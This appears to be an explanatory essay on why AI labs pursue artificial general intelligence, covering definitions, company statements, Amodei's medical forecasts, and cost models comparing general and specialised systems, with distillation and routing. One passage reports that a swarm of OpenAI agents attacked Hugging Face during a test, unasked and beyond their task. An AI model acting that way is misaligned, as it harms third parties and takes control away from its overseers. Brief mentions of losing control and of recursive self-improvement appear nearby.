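# Why AI companies try to build artificial general intelligence

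## What the labs say they are building, and the reasons they give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) name it as their goal. They could aim for something more modest, such as separate systems for designing drugs, writing software and forecasting the weather. Engineers already build systems like that, and some work extremely well. The companies give several reasons for preferring one system that does everything, but their critics suspect that other reasons matter more.

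### General and specialised systems

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind launched in 2020, is a specialised system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists had found very hard to work out. It cannot translate a letter or play chess. A general system is one model that people use for many unrelated tasks. For example, a large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini can draft a contract, repair a program and check a proof. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, the difference is that a general system can apply knowledge from one setting in another without retraining for each task. This ability comes in degrees, and a language model has more of it than AlphaFold but not necessarily enough to count as AGI.

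A language model starts out as an enormous set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. Scaling means training with more parameters, more data and more computing power. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, credits scaling and better algorithms with the large improvements of recent years. Some researchers go further and hold that scaling simple methods is enough to produce general ability, a view called the scaling hypothesis.

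Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. Someone who knows Spanish learns Italian faster, and something similar can happen inside a model, because it uses the same parameters for every task and can apply what it learns from one to the others. Training on a new task can also damage performance on an old one. Separate specialised systems neither help nor harm each other in this way. If a general system is more than a collection of narrow ones, transfer is probably the reason.

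Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding attempts that succeed. DQN, an early DeepMind program, learned to play 49 Atari video games this way, from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. It shows how ambiguous the word "general" can be, because the researchers used one general method for all the games but trained a separate, specialised network for each one.

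### Where the term came from

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence back to at least 1955, when John McCarthy and colleagues proposed the Dartmouth conference on AI. The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, but seems to confuse it with the ambition. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the term was coined as a counterpoint to the "expert systems" of the day, which followed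 rules within one narrow field.

Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the existing term, "strong AI", partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which he found an insulting name for systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about the new term, pointing out that no real system will ever be totally general.

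### Definitions with a purpose inside them

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018 and still on its website, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition already implies part of the reason for building AGI, since it measures success by work that people will pay for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that it assumes other work is worth less. They find the same focus on economic value in other proposed measures. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, and Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, has suggested asking whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

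For years, OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its earliest investors, agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so they had to decide what would count as AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays reporting by The Information, the agreement called for a system that outperforms people at most commercially valuable work and can generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. That looks like evidence of a commercial motive, although lawyers on both sides also needed a measurable definition.

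*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In an amended agreement of April 2026, OpenAI (2026) committed to revenue-share payments to Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this wording as the end of the clause.

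Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", valuable for the discoveries it could make. He has in mind many copies of one model working in parallel, though the phrase could equally describe a group of specialists.

A machine could meet one of these definitions and not another. It could outperform people at most paid work without making a scientific discovery. A country of geniuses might cure several diseases and leave most cooks and plumbers in their jobs. The profit threshold is the oddest definition, at least as it appears in some summaries of the reporting on the contract, which mention only the profits. By that standard, a narrow but very profitable advertising system would qualify as AGI, while a model that could do everything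 a person can would not qualify if its makers gave it away.

The goal has also narrowed over time. According to Science News, the original idea included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind, most of the field limited the goal to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those. Each narrower definition makes it easier for a company to claim it has built AGI. Demis Hassabis, the third co-founder of DeepMind, has resisted this narrowing. In an interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he insisted that AGI means all the cognitive abilities humans have, and warned against using it as a marketing term.

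### What each company says it wants

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The same wording appears in its 2018 charter, where OpenAI also says it will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI itself, but the company used a different version in between. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?*, a list of companies' aims from early 2025, noted that OpenAI had begun to speak of building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the company dropped the safety language when it restructured as a for-profit business.

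OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set out three more concrete goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, but they also write that they do not want to automate everything. That is slightly at odds with the charter's definition, though a machine can be better than people at a job without taking it. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) adds a political reason, which is to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible so that a few companies do not hold the power. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human empowerment as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it.

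DeepMind's founders set the goal before they had much of a business. Hassabis told Fortune that they started the company in 2010 with the mission of solving intelligence. Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, and Aguirre quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement included a commitment to pursue general AI. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes him as saying that he has worked towards AGI his "whole life" and that human health is the most important application of AI. He also still heads Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that works only on drug discovery, so he is pursuing the health aim through specialised AI as well.

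Anthropic's aims are clearest in the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal firm.

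Aguirre collected statements from five more companies. These statements are older than the ones above, and some of the companies may have changed their wording since.

| Company | Stated aim, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Build general intelligence, release it openly and make it widely available |
| xAI | Build a "good AGI" in order to understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | "Explore the essence of AGI" |
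| Alibaba | Get closer to AGI by combining stronger models with large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Zhipu AI | Develop video-generating models as a pathway to AGI |

Alibaba and Zhipu describe how they plan to build AGI but not why. The reasons xAI and DeepSeek give sound more like scientific curiosity than commercial interest.

### The subtraction test

People who defend the pursuit of AGI give four reasons. One is that a general system would have specific capabilities nobody has now, such as curing diseases that have defeated researchers. Another is efficiency, the idea that one model which shares what it learns across tasks costs less than hundreds that each start from scratch. Some say AGI is inevitable, whatever any one company decides. Others cite competition, since a company that holds back may lose to one that does not. The companies' own statements discuss capabilities at length,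 competition a fair amount, and efficiency much less. When Altman writes about costs in *Our principles*, he is discussing cheaper infrastructure, which would help specialised systems too.

The subtraction test checks whether any of this is a reason to want generality. In this thought experiment, separate narrow models supply every capability that a company hopes to get from AGI, each as well as a general system would. These capabilities include mathematical reasoning, projects that run for months, automated research, and ordinary office work. If nothing of value is missing, then "AGI" is just a short name for these capabilities, and a company that says it wants AGI really wants them.

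If the narrow models could not adapt to new situations, adaptability could go on the list like any other capability. A more interesting objection is that nobody can finish the list, because nobody knows which problems will matter in ten years and narrow models cover only the ones their builders thought of. This seems right, but it is an argument for flexibility, which may not require generality. Bacteria, for example, are among the most adaptable organisms but are not considered general intelligences.

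OpenAI's automated AI researcher can be listed as a single item, but it would have to read papers, write programs, plan experiments and notice when a result makes no sense, and a model that can do all that is already fairly general. The "personal AGI" is even harder to replace with narrow models, because its user wants it to handle whatever comes up. A program might pass each request to the right narrow model, but if it worked well enough, the user would have trouble telling it from a general system.

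Breadth also differs from generality. One system might have a thousand capabilities with no transfer between them, while another has only a hundred, each of which extends to problems slightly beyond its training. The broad system is more useful at first. But the other may be able to use what it knows in one field to make a start in the next, and go on to fields far from anything in its training. If it can keep doing this, it has an ability that no collection of separate models has. If transfer stops after a step or two, the broad system remains more useful, and breadth was what people wanted all along. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

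It can still make sense to want AGI as a means to other things, just as people want money for what it buys. The test divides the four reasons into two pairs. Capabilities and efficiency are claims that a general system is the best or cheapest way to get what is on the list, and evidence can count for or against them. Inevitability and competition fall outside the test, since an executive could think generality worthless in itself and still build a general system because a rival will.

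### Motive, justification and cause

Someone who asks why a company is building AGI may be asking about a motive, a justification or a cause. A motive is what moves a person to act, and a justification is the reason that person gives to others. A cause is whatever made something happen, whether or not anyone intended it.

In *Our principles*, Altman concedes that OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and he attributes this to a belief in universal prosperity. He presents the belief as a motive, but in a public statement of principles it is also a justification, and outsiders cannot directly check whether it came before or after the purchases. The purchases also depended on investors, whatever Altman believed. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI explained that increasingly powerful AI "requires a lot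 of capital", and it could not have bought the computing power without investors willing to provide that capital.

A company's argument for building AGI can be sound even if it isn't the company's real reason for building it. A lab that cares only about profit might still cure a disease, and the cure would be worth having. A founder can also sincerely want to help humanity and be wrong that AGI is the way to do it. Evidence about a company's motives therefore doesn't show whether its argument is sound.

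A company's motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different actions. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A company that mainly wanted AGI to go well could keep this promise fairly easily, but one that mainly wanted to build AGI itself would look for reasons why the rival did not qualify.

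## The argument that a general system would solve problems people cannot

The companies give this reason at the greatest length, and it is older than any of them. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes the classic version, in which the British statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) also claims that human survival depends on building it early.

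Designing machines is the only intellectual ability a machine needs to start an intelligence explosion. But for that machine to be the last invention people need to make, it or one of its successors must be general enough to invent vaccines, batteries and everything else that people would otherwise invent.

DeepMind made a similar idea its founding aim. According to IBTimes UK, Hassabis described the company as an Apollo Programme for AI whose mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote of answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) called AGI the "ultimate general-purpose tool" for understanding the universe. In 2025 he said that AI might one day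 help to cure all disease, according to Dattani and Trefethen's podcast about medicine.

### Amodei's version

Amodei was a graduate student in theoretical physics when his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and he switched fields to work on human disease. Within four years a new treatment turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable, according to a 2025 profile in Big Technology. Amodei later studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford, where the problems felt "beyond human scale". Understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to him the only technology that could work at that scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up medical research.

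Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks and direct experiments through lab robots or human assistants, and it runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To estimate how much this would speed up science, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply. He lists five things that could be:

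- Time in the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Predictability. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can forecast only slightly further ahead.
- Human permission. Laws, habits and governments hold back some technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
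- Physical possibility. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, however clever its designer.

Amodei expects most of these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time. For instance, AI might find ways to use cell cultures to learn what used to require live animals.

Amodei bases his optimism about biology on an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that a shortage of talent limits their number, because the same few people often make several of them, frequently in small projects that nobody thought promising. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of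 the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that they would then come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Scientists who make several great discoveries may be unusually talented, but they may also have better laboratories. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have had to wait for some other tool.

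Amodei expects AI to help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most genetic disease, and prevent Alzheimer's. He also expects better treatments for diabetes and heart disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He supports some of these forecasts by extending trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. But a 2% annual decline compounds to only 64% over fifty years and 87% over a century, so even if AI delivered a century of progress at that rate much sooner, the reduction would be less than 95%.

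In the 2024 essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the "next 5–10 years". Three months before that, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had written that powerful AI was a year or two away if scaling kept working, so he has either moved the forecast slightly earlier or become less exact about when the 5 to 10 years start.

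### Four premises

Good, Hassabis and Amodei differ in the details, but a full version of the argument needs four premises:

1. Thinking is the bottleneck on the problems that matter.
2. Nobody knows how to build a specialised solver for each of these problems.
3. People can build a general solver sooner than the specialised ones.
4. People will use the general solver on these problems.

### Where thinking is not the bottleneck

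In a paper on the life sciences, OpenAI itself says clinical trials are the bottleneck for new drugs. An innovative drug spends a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, and only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of trials are approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so regulatory review is no longer the slowest part.

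Better thinking could still prevent many of the failures. At a success rate of 7.9%, companies test about 13 drugs for each one that wins approval, and an AI that doubled the rate would halve that number. But each successful drug would still need years of testing unless trials became shorter.

Amodei thinks trials of AI-designed drugs would go faster. He argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, because measuring a small effect takes a huge study. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year.

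Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. A 2026 Marginal Revolution post with the same title quotes some of Teslo's reasons. Recruiting 1,000 patients across 10 sites takes time, however good the drug is. AI also needs rich data from human patients to design good drugs, and much of it has to come from early trials. The COVID vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could soon see who caught it. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, they have to wait for people to age or find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

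Amodei has since conceded part of this. In June 2026 he wrote that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that without reforms AI would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, simulated control groups so that trials need fewer patients, and early signs of disease as evidence that a drug works. These proposals are sensible, but they make his medical forecast depend partly on politics.

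Data is a harder problem. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. Transformer points out that no such collection exists for cancer, and that scientists have to grow the data they need "at the pace of natural aging". AI is also best at problems about single molecules, which are furthest from the diseases that kill most people. Fortune (2026) reported that as of January 2026, Isomorphic Labs had yet to move a drug into clinical trials, five years after the breakthrough it was building on. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, accepts the goal of compressing decades of biology but argues that it requires much faster experiments and better datasets.

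Amodei answers that critics are picturing a tool for analysing data, while he means a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments and invents new ways to measure things. In 2024 even Hassabis said that people still had to ask the question and develop the hypothesis, and that AI "just sort of analyses data right now" (Axios, *AI gets its Nobel moment*, 2024). Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science programme, now describes a transition to AI agents that generate their own hypotheses (*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, 2026). If that transition continues, AI can help produce the missing data, but the experiments will still be limited by how fast cells grow.

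The AI Now Institute criticises Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for dismissing AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now thinks the response to climate change lacks political will, international cooperation, and support for people who have lost their homes. Amodei hopes that AI research will make clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat cheap enough to answer many of the objections to climate policy. That would reduce the political will required, though someone would still have to pay to house the people who have lost their homes. Schmidt's argument is weaker, because people who cannot coordinate may also fail to carry out an AGI's plan.

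AI Now also complains that promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work. A defender of AGI could answer that people who already knew the solution wouldn't need AGI. This is fair, but it makes the promise hard to check, and Amodei is unusual in naming mechanisms that biologists can debate. The premise looks strongest in mathematics, where a proof doesn't require clinical trials, weaker in medicine, and weakest in politics.

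### Problems that specialised solvers can handle

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said a problem is suitable for AI when it has an enormous number of combinations to search, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Predicting protein structure met all three conditions. A typical protein could fold in an estimated 10³⁰⁰ ways, and a long-running competition scored each team's predictions against structures found by experiment.

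Kohli says that DeepMind looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would help solve many others, and builds specialised tools for them. One of these tools, GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable, though chemists still have to make and test the promising ones. People do know how to build a specialised solver for problems like these.

Alzheimer's is harder than protein folding because nobody is sure what causes it, so nobody knows exactly which data to collect or what a specialised model should optimise. A general system would lack the same data, but if it worked as Amodei imagines, it could decide what to measure, invent the instrument and direct the experiments until the problem was more like protein folding. A specialised model might then solve it, and Amodei expects general AI to design more tools like AlphaFold. The best argument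 for generality may therefore be that a general system could do the work needed before a specialised model can be used, which took human scientists decades for proteins.

A general system might also help with problems that nobody can foresee, because it would already exist when a new threat arrived. That is probably the most charitable way to read Good's remark about survival. But people can prepare for some surprises without a general system. mRNA technology lets researchers design a vaccine against almost any virus, in principle, and adapt it quickly, so the technology was useful against a virus that did not exist when they developed it. A flexible tool in each field might cover most surprises of this kind, but it would help less with a problem that involves several fields. Kohli sees an advantage for AI there, because it can draw on both genomics and high-energy physics, while almost no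 human is an expert in both.

### Whether the general solver comes first

DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, and ten years later it solved protein structure prediction with a specialised system. Different teams can build specialised systems at the same time, so to come first, a general system would have to be finished before the slowest one that matters, rather than within the total time they would take one after another.

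A further objection is that building a general solver may first require solving many narrow problems. An artificial biologist has to read papers, interpret images, operate equipment and keep track of a project for months. If engineers have to solve each of these separately, the general system will arrive last and have less left to do. The reply is that scaling improves many abilities at once, so engineers don't have to solve one field before making progress in another. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now did most of the programming at the big AI companies, and that AI had improved about as much in physics, law and translation.

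Some critics also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, which seems to rule out a general solver. But nearly all possible problems are patternless, and nobody needs to solve them. A general solver only has to do well on real-world problems, which share much more structure.

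Good's loop, in which AI builds better AI, could also make a general problem solver arrive sooner. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Two years earlier he had expected this effect to be smaller than people might imagine, and he now wants to slow it down.

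### What people would use it for

Amodei wants to slow AI down because people might lose control of it, which is much the same concern that led Good to attach a condition to his claim about the last invention. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. A general system that can cure diseases but does not stay under control could leave people worse off than reliable narrow systems would. Amodei says the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments regulate it, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed that building AI safely was impossible.

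Even a system that does exactly what its users want may not be used on the problems in the argument. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because both sides of a conflict can use it. He is more hopeful about sharing the medical benefits, and guesses that perhaps half of them could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, given a huge effort. Some of the problems may also be less profitable than other work, which would give the system's owner a reason to use it on something else. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, where researchers have strong laboratory models of the disease but the high cost of trials still deters investors.

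### Research or broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that an AI company can earn more by automating work across the economy than by automating research. US labour productivity, the value that workers produce per hour, rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They credit research and development with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. They attribute about half to giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest to sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that can automate work therefore has a much bigger market outside the laboratory, especially because other firms capture much of the value of its research.

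Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over science first. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, or planning and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

They thought that automating AI research alone was unlikely to speed up AI dramatically, because researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. The acceleration that Amodei describes counts against this part of their case, although a shortage of computing power could still end that acceleration. Handling toxic materials, however, still requires a person or a good robot.

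Erdil and Barnett's figures for the wider economy are harder to dismiss, but they measure what research adds to output, which can be very different from its value to people. A cure for Alzheimer's might do little for productivity, since most patients have retired, but would still be worth an enormous amount to them and their families. Hassabis and Amodei could accept every figure and still put research first. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

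They are more persuasive about what companies will do. If office work pays better than biology, a lab that needs revenue has a good reason to build a general system and sell it to offices first, even if the system never cures a disease.

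## The argument that one general system costs less than many specialised ones

Office work includes hundreds of tasks that AI might do, such as answering customers, checking invoices and summarising contracts. A company that wants to sell AI to offices could train a separate model for each task or one model for all of them. The efficiency argument is that one model costs less, because it saves money on training, on learning what the tasks have in common, and on running the business.

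Training a model costs the same whether it later does one job or a hundred, so a general model spreads that cost over more work. Transfer also saves money. The model develops shared representations, which are internal patterns that serve many tasks, so it learns ordinary language only once for both invoices and contracts. A company with one model also has only one product to maintain and sell. Each improvement reaches every customer, and a customer who bought the model for invoices can try it on contracts right away. A flaw also reaches every customer, though one flaw is probably easier to find and fix than a hundred.

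Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that sharing one model across many tasks also has a drawback. A model has limited capacity and computing power, and whatever it uses for unrelated tasks is unavailable for the task at hand. They compare such a model to a generalist organism, which has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. The drawback is probably smaller for tasks that have a lot in common, such as processing invoices and contracts, than for tasks that have almost nothing in common, such as processing invoices and predicting protein shapes.

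### The cost condition

Suppose there are *n* tasks of equal size, and users send *q* queries (requests to a model) for each task. The general model costs *F* to train and *c* per query. Each specialised model costs *f* to train and *d* per query. If both kinds do the work equally well, the general model is cheaper when

*F + nqc < n(f + qd)*

The left side is the cost of training one model and answering every query with it. The right side is the cost of training *n* specialised models and answering the same queries with them.

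In an invented example, a general model costs $1 billion to train and each specialised model costs $10 million. If a query costs the same either way, the general model breaks even when it replaces 100 specialised ones.

Suppose the general model costs one cent more per query, perhaps because it is larger. At 500 million queries per task, that adds $5 million, half of what the company saves by not training a specialist. Each task then saves only $5 million, so the company needs 200 tasks to recover the $1 billion. At a billion queries per task, the extra cost is $10 million, which cancels the saving, so adding more tasks no longer helps the company break even.

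| Extra cost per query of the general model | Queries per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 100 |
| 1 cent | 500 million | 200 |
| 1 cent | 1 billion | Never |

In general, the break-even number is *F / (f − q(c − d))*, as long as the denominator is positive. Under this formula, general models cost less when there are many tasks that each come up fairly rarely, and specialised models cost less when a few tasks come up constantly.

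Once the $1 billion for the general model is spent, a company adding a task only has to compare the extra cents per query with the cost of training a new specialist. In the example, the specialist costs $10 million and the general model is cheaper for any task with fewer than a billion queries, so almost nobody will train a specialist for a task that rarely comes up.

The number of tasks, *n*, is the hardest quantity in the formula to define. "Checking invoices" could be one task, or forty if each country's tax rules count separately, so dividing the work into more tasks can make the general model look cheaper. The fair way is to count how many specialised models the work would need, but that is hard to know before somebody has tried to build them.

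### What training and queries really cost

The available figures for training mostly cover a company's whole programme, not a single model. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025, and another $2.7 billion on answering queries. Its total expenses were about $9.7 billion. The $4.1 billion covers experiments and several models, so it overstates the cost of any one model. But a lab can't produce a successful model without experiments, so a company deciding whether to be in this business should count the cost of both.

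If *F* were $4.1 billion, each specialised model still cost the invented $10 million, and queries cost the same either way, the general model would have to handle 410 tasks to break even. That seems achievable for a model that people use for law, programming and biology, though again it depends on what counts as a separate task.

Spending has grown a lot since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI. These totals combine training with answering queries, so they don't show how fast *F* is rising. The computation used to train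 a frontier language model may be a better guide, and Epoch AI says it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Computation gets cheaper over time, so training costs have presumably grown more slowly.

The price of a query has also fallen sharply for a fixed standard of work. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by a factor of about 13 a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by a factor of about 75 a year, and the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies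 can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of 5 to 10 times a year. The earlier estimates it cites range from about 3 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The exact rate is uncertain, but all of these estimates are very large by the standards of other industries.

If both kinds of query became 13 times cheaper, the one-cent difference in the example would fall to less than a tenth of a cent, and a billion queries would cost $0.77 million more on the general model instead of $10 million more. The general model would then break even at about 108 tasks, whereas at the original prices it never would. So falling prices help general models, provided that people keep asking the same number of questions.

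When queries get cheaper, people send more of them, and many also move to the newest and most expensive model. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in one month. At that scale, even a small difference in price is worth a lot of effort to remove.

Customers can spend less without switching to specialised models. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost. These mid-tier models are still general, as is GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's size is separate from its breadth, since a small model can do many things moderately well and a large one could be built only to predict the weather. Much of the evidence that people cite for specialised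 models supports using smaller models, whether or not they are specialised.

### Distillation and routing

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, called the "teacher". An engineer sends the teacher thousands of questions of the kind the small model will face, then trains the small model on the answers. A small model that will only sort customer complaints can learn from examples of the teacher sorting them, and doesn't need the teacher's other abilities, such as answering chemistry questions.

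Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, say that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to adapt a small model to a task. Even at 30 cents an answer, 100,000 answers would cost $30,000. They also describe small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on samples from its R1 model. One of these, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet they compare it with.

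With distillation, a general model can pay for itself as a teacher even at a billion queries per task, where it never could in the earlier example. Suppose a distilled model costs $100,000 to make and is as cheap per query as a specialist trained from scratch. If the general model costs one cent more per query, distilling is worthwhile for any task with more than 10 million queries. The company still has to pay $1 billion for the teacher, but it saves nearly $10 million on each specialist compared with training from scratch, so it breaks even at about 101 tasks, regardless of the number of queries.

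The specialised models answer all the queries, but they are cheap because somebody has already paid for a general one. Comparing "one general model" with "many specialised models" assumes that these are separate investments, but with distillation the general model is part of the cost of the specialised ones. The company that paid for the general model may also not be the one that saves money, which is a problem for a lab that hopes to recover its training costs.

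Routing also makes the choice between one general system and many specialised ones less clear-cut. A router is a program, often a small model itself, that sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much and can handle 90% of the queries, the combination costs about 15% of what the expensive model would cost alone, plus the cost of the router.

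A router has to estimate how hard a question is without answering it. "Can I deduct this?", for example, may be trivial or may require a tax lawyer. Sending more questions to the expensive model reduces the savings, and sending fewer leads to more bad answers, so a company can adjust the tradeoff between cost and quality but can't eliminate it.

A router with several models behind it looks like one general system to customers, who pay one bill and type into one box. So a company doesn't need a single model to get the savings of selling a single product, although it still has to maintain all the models behind the router.

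### The case for small models

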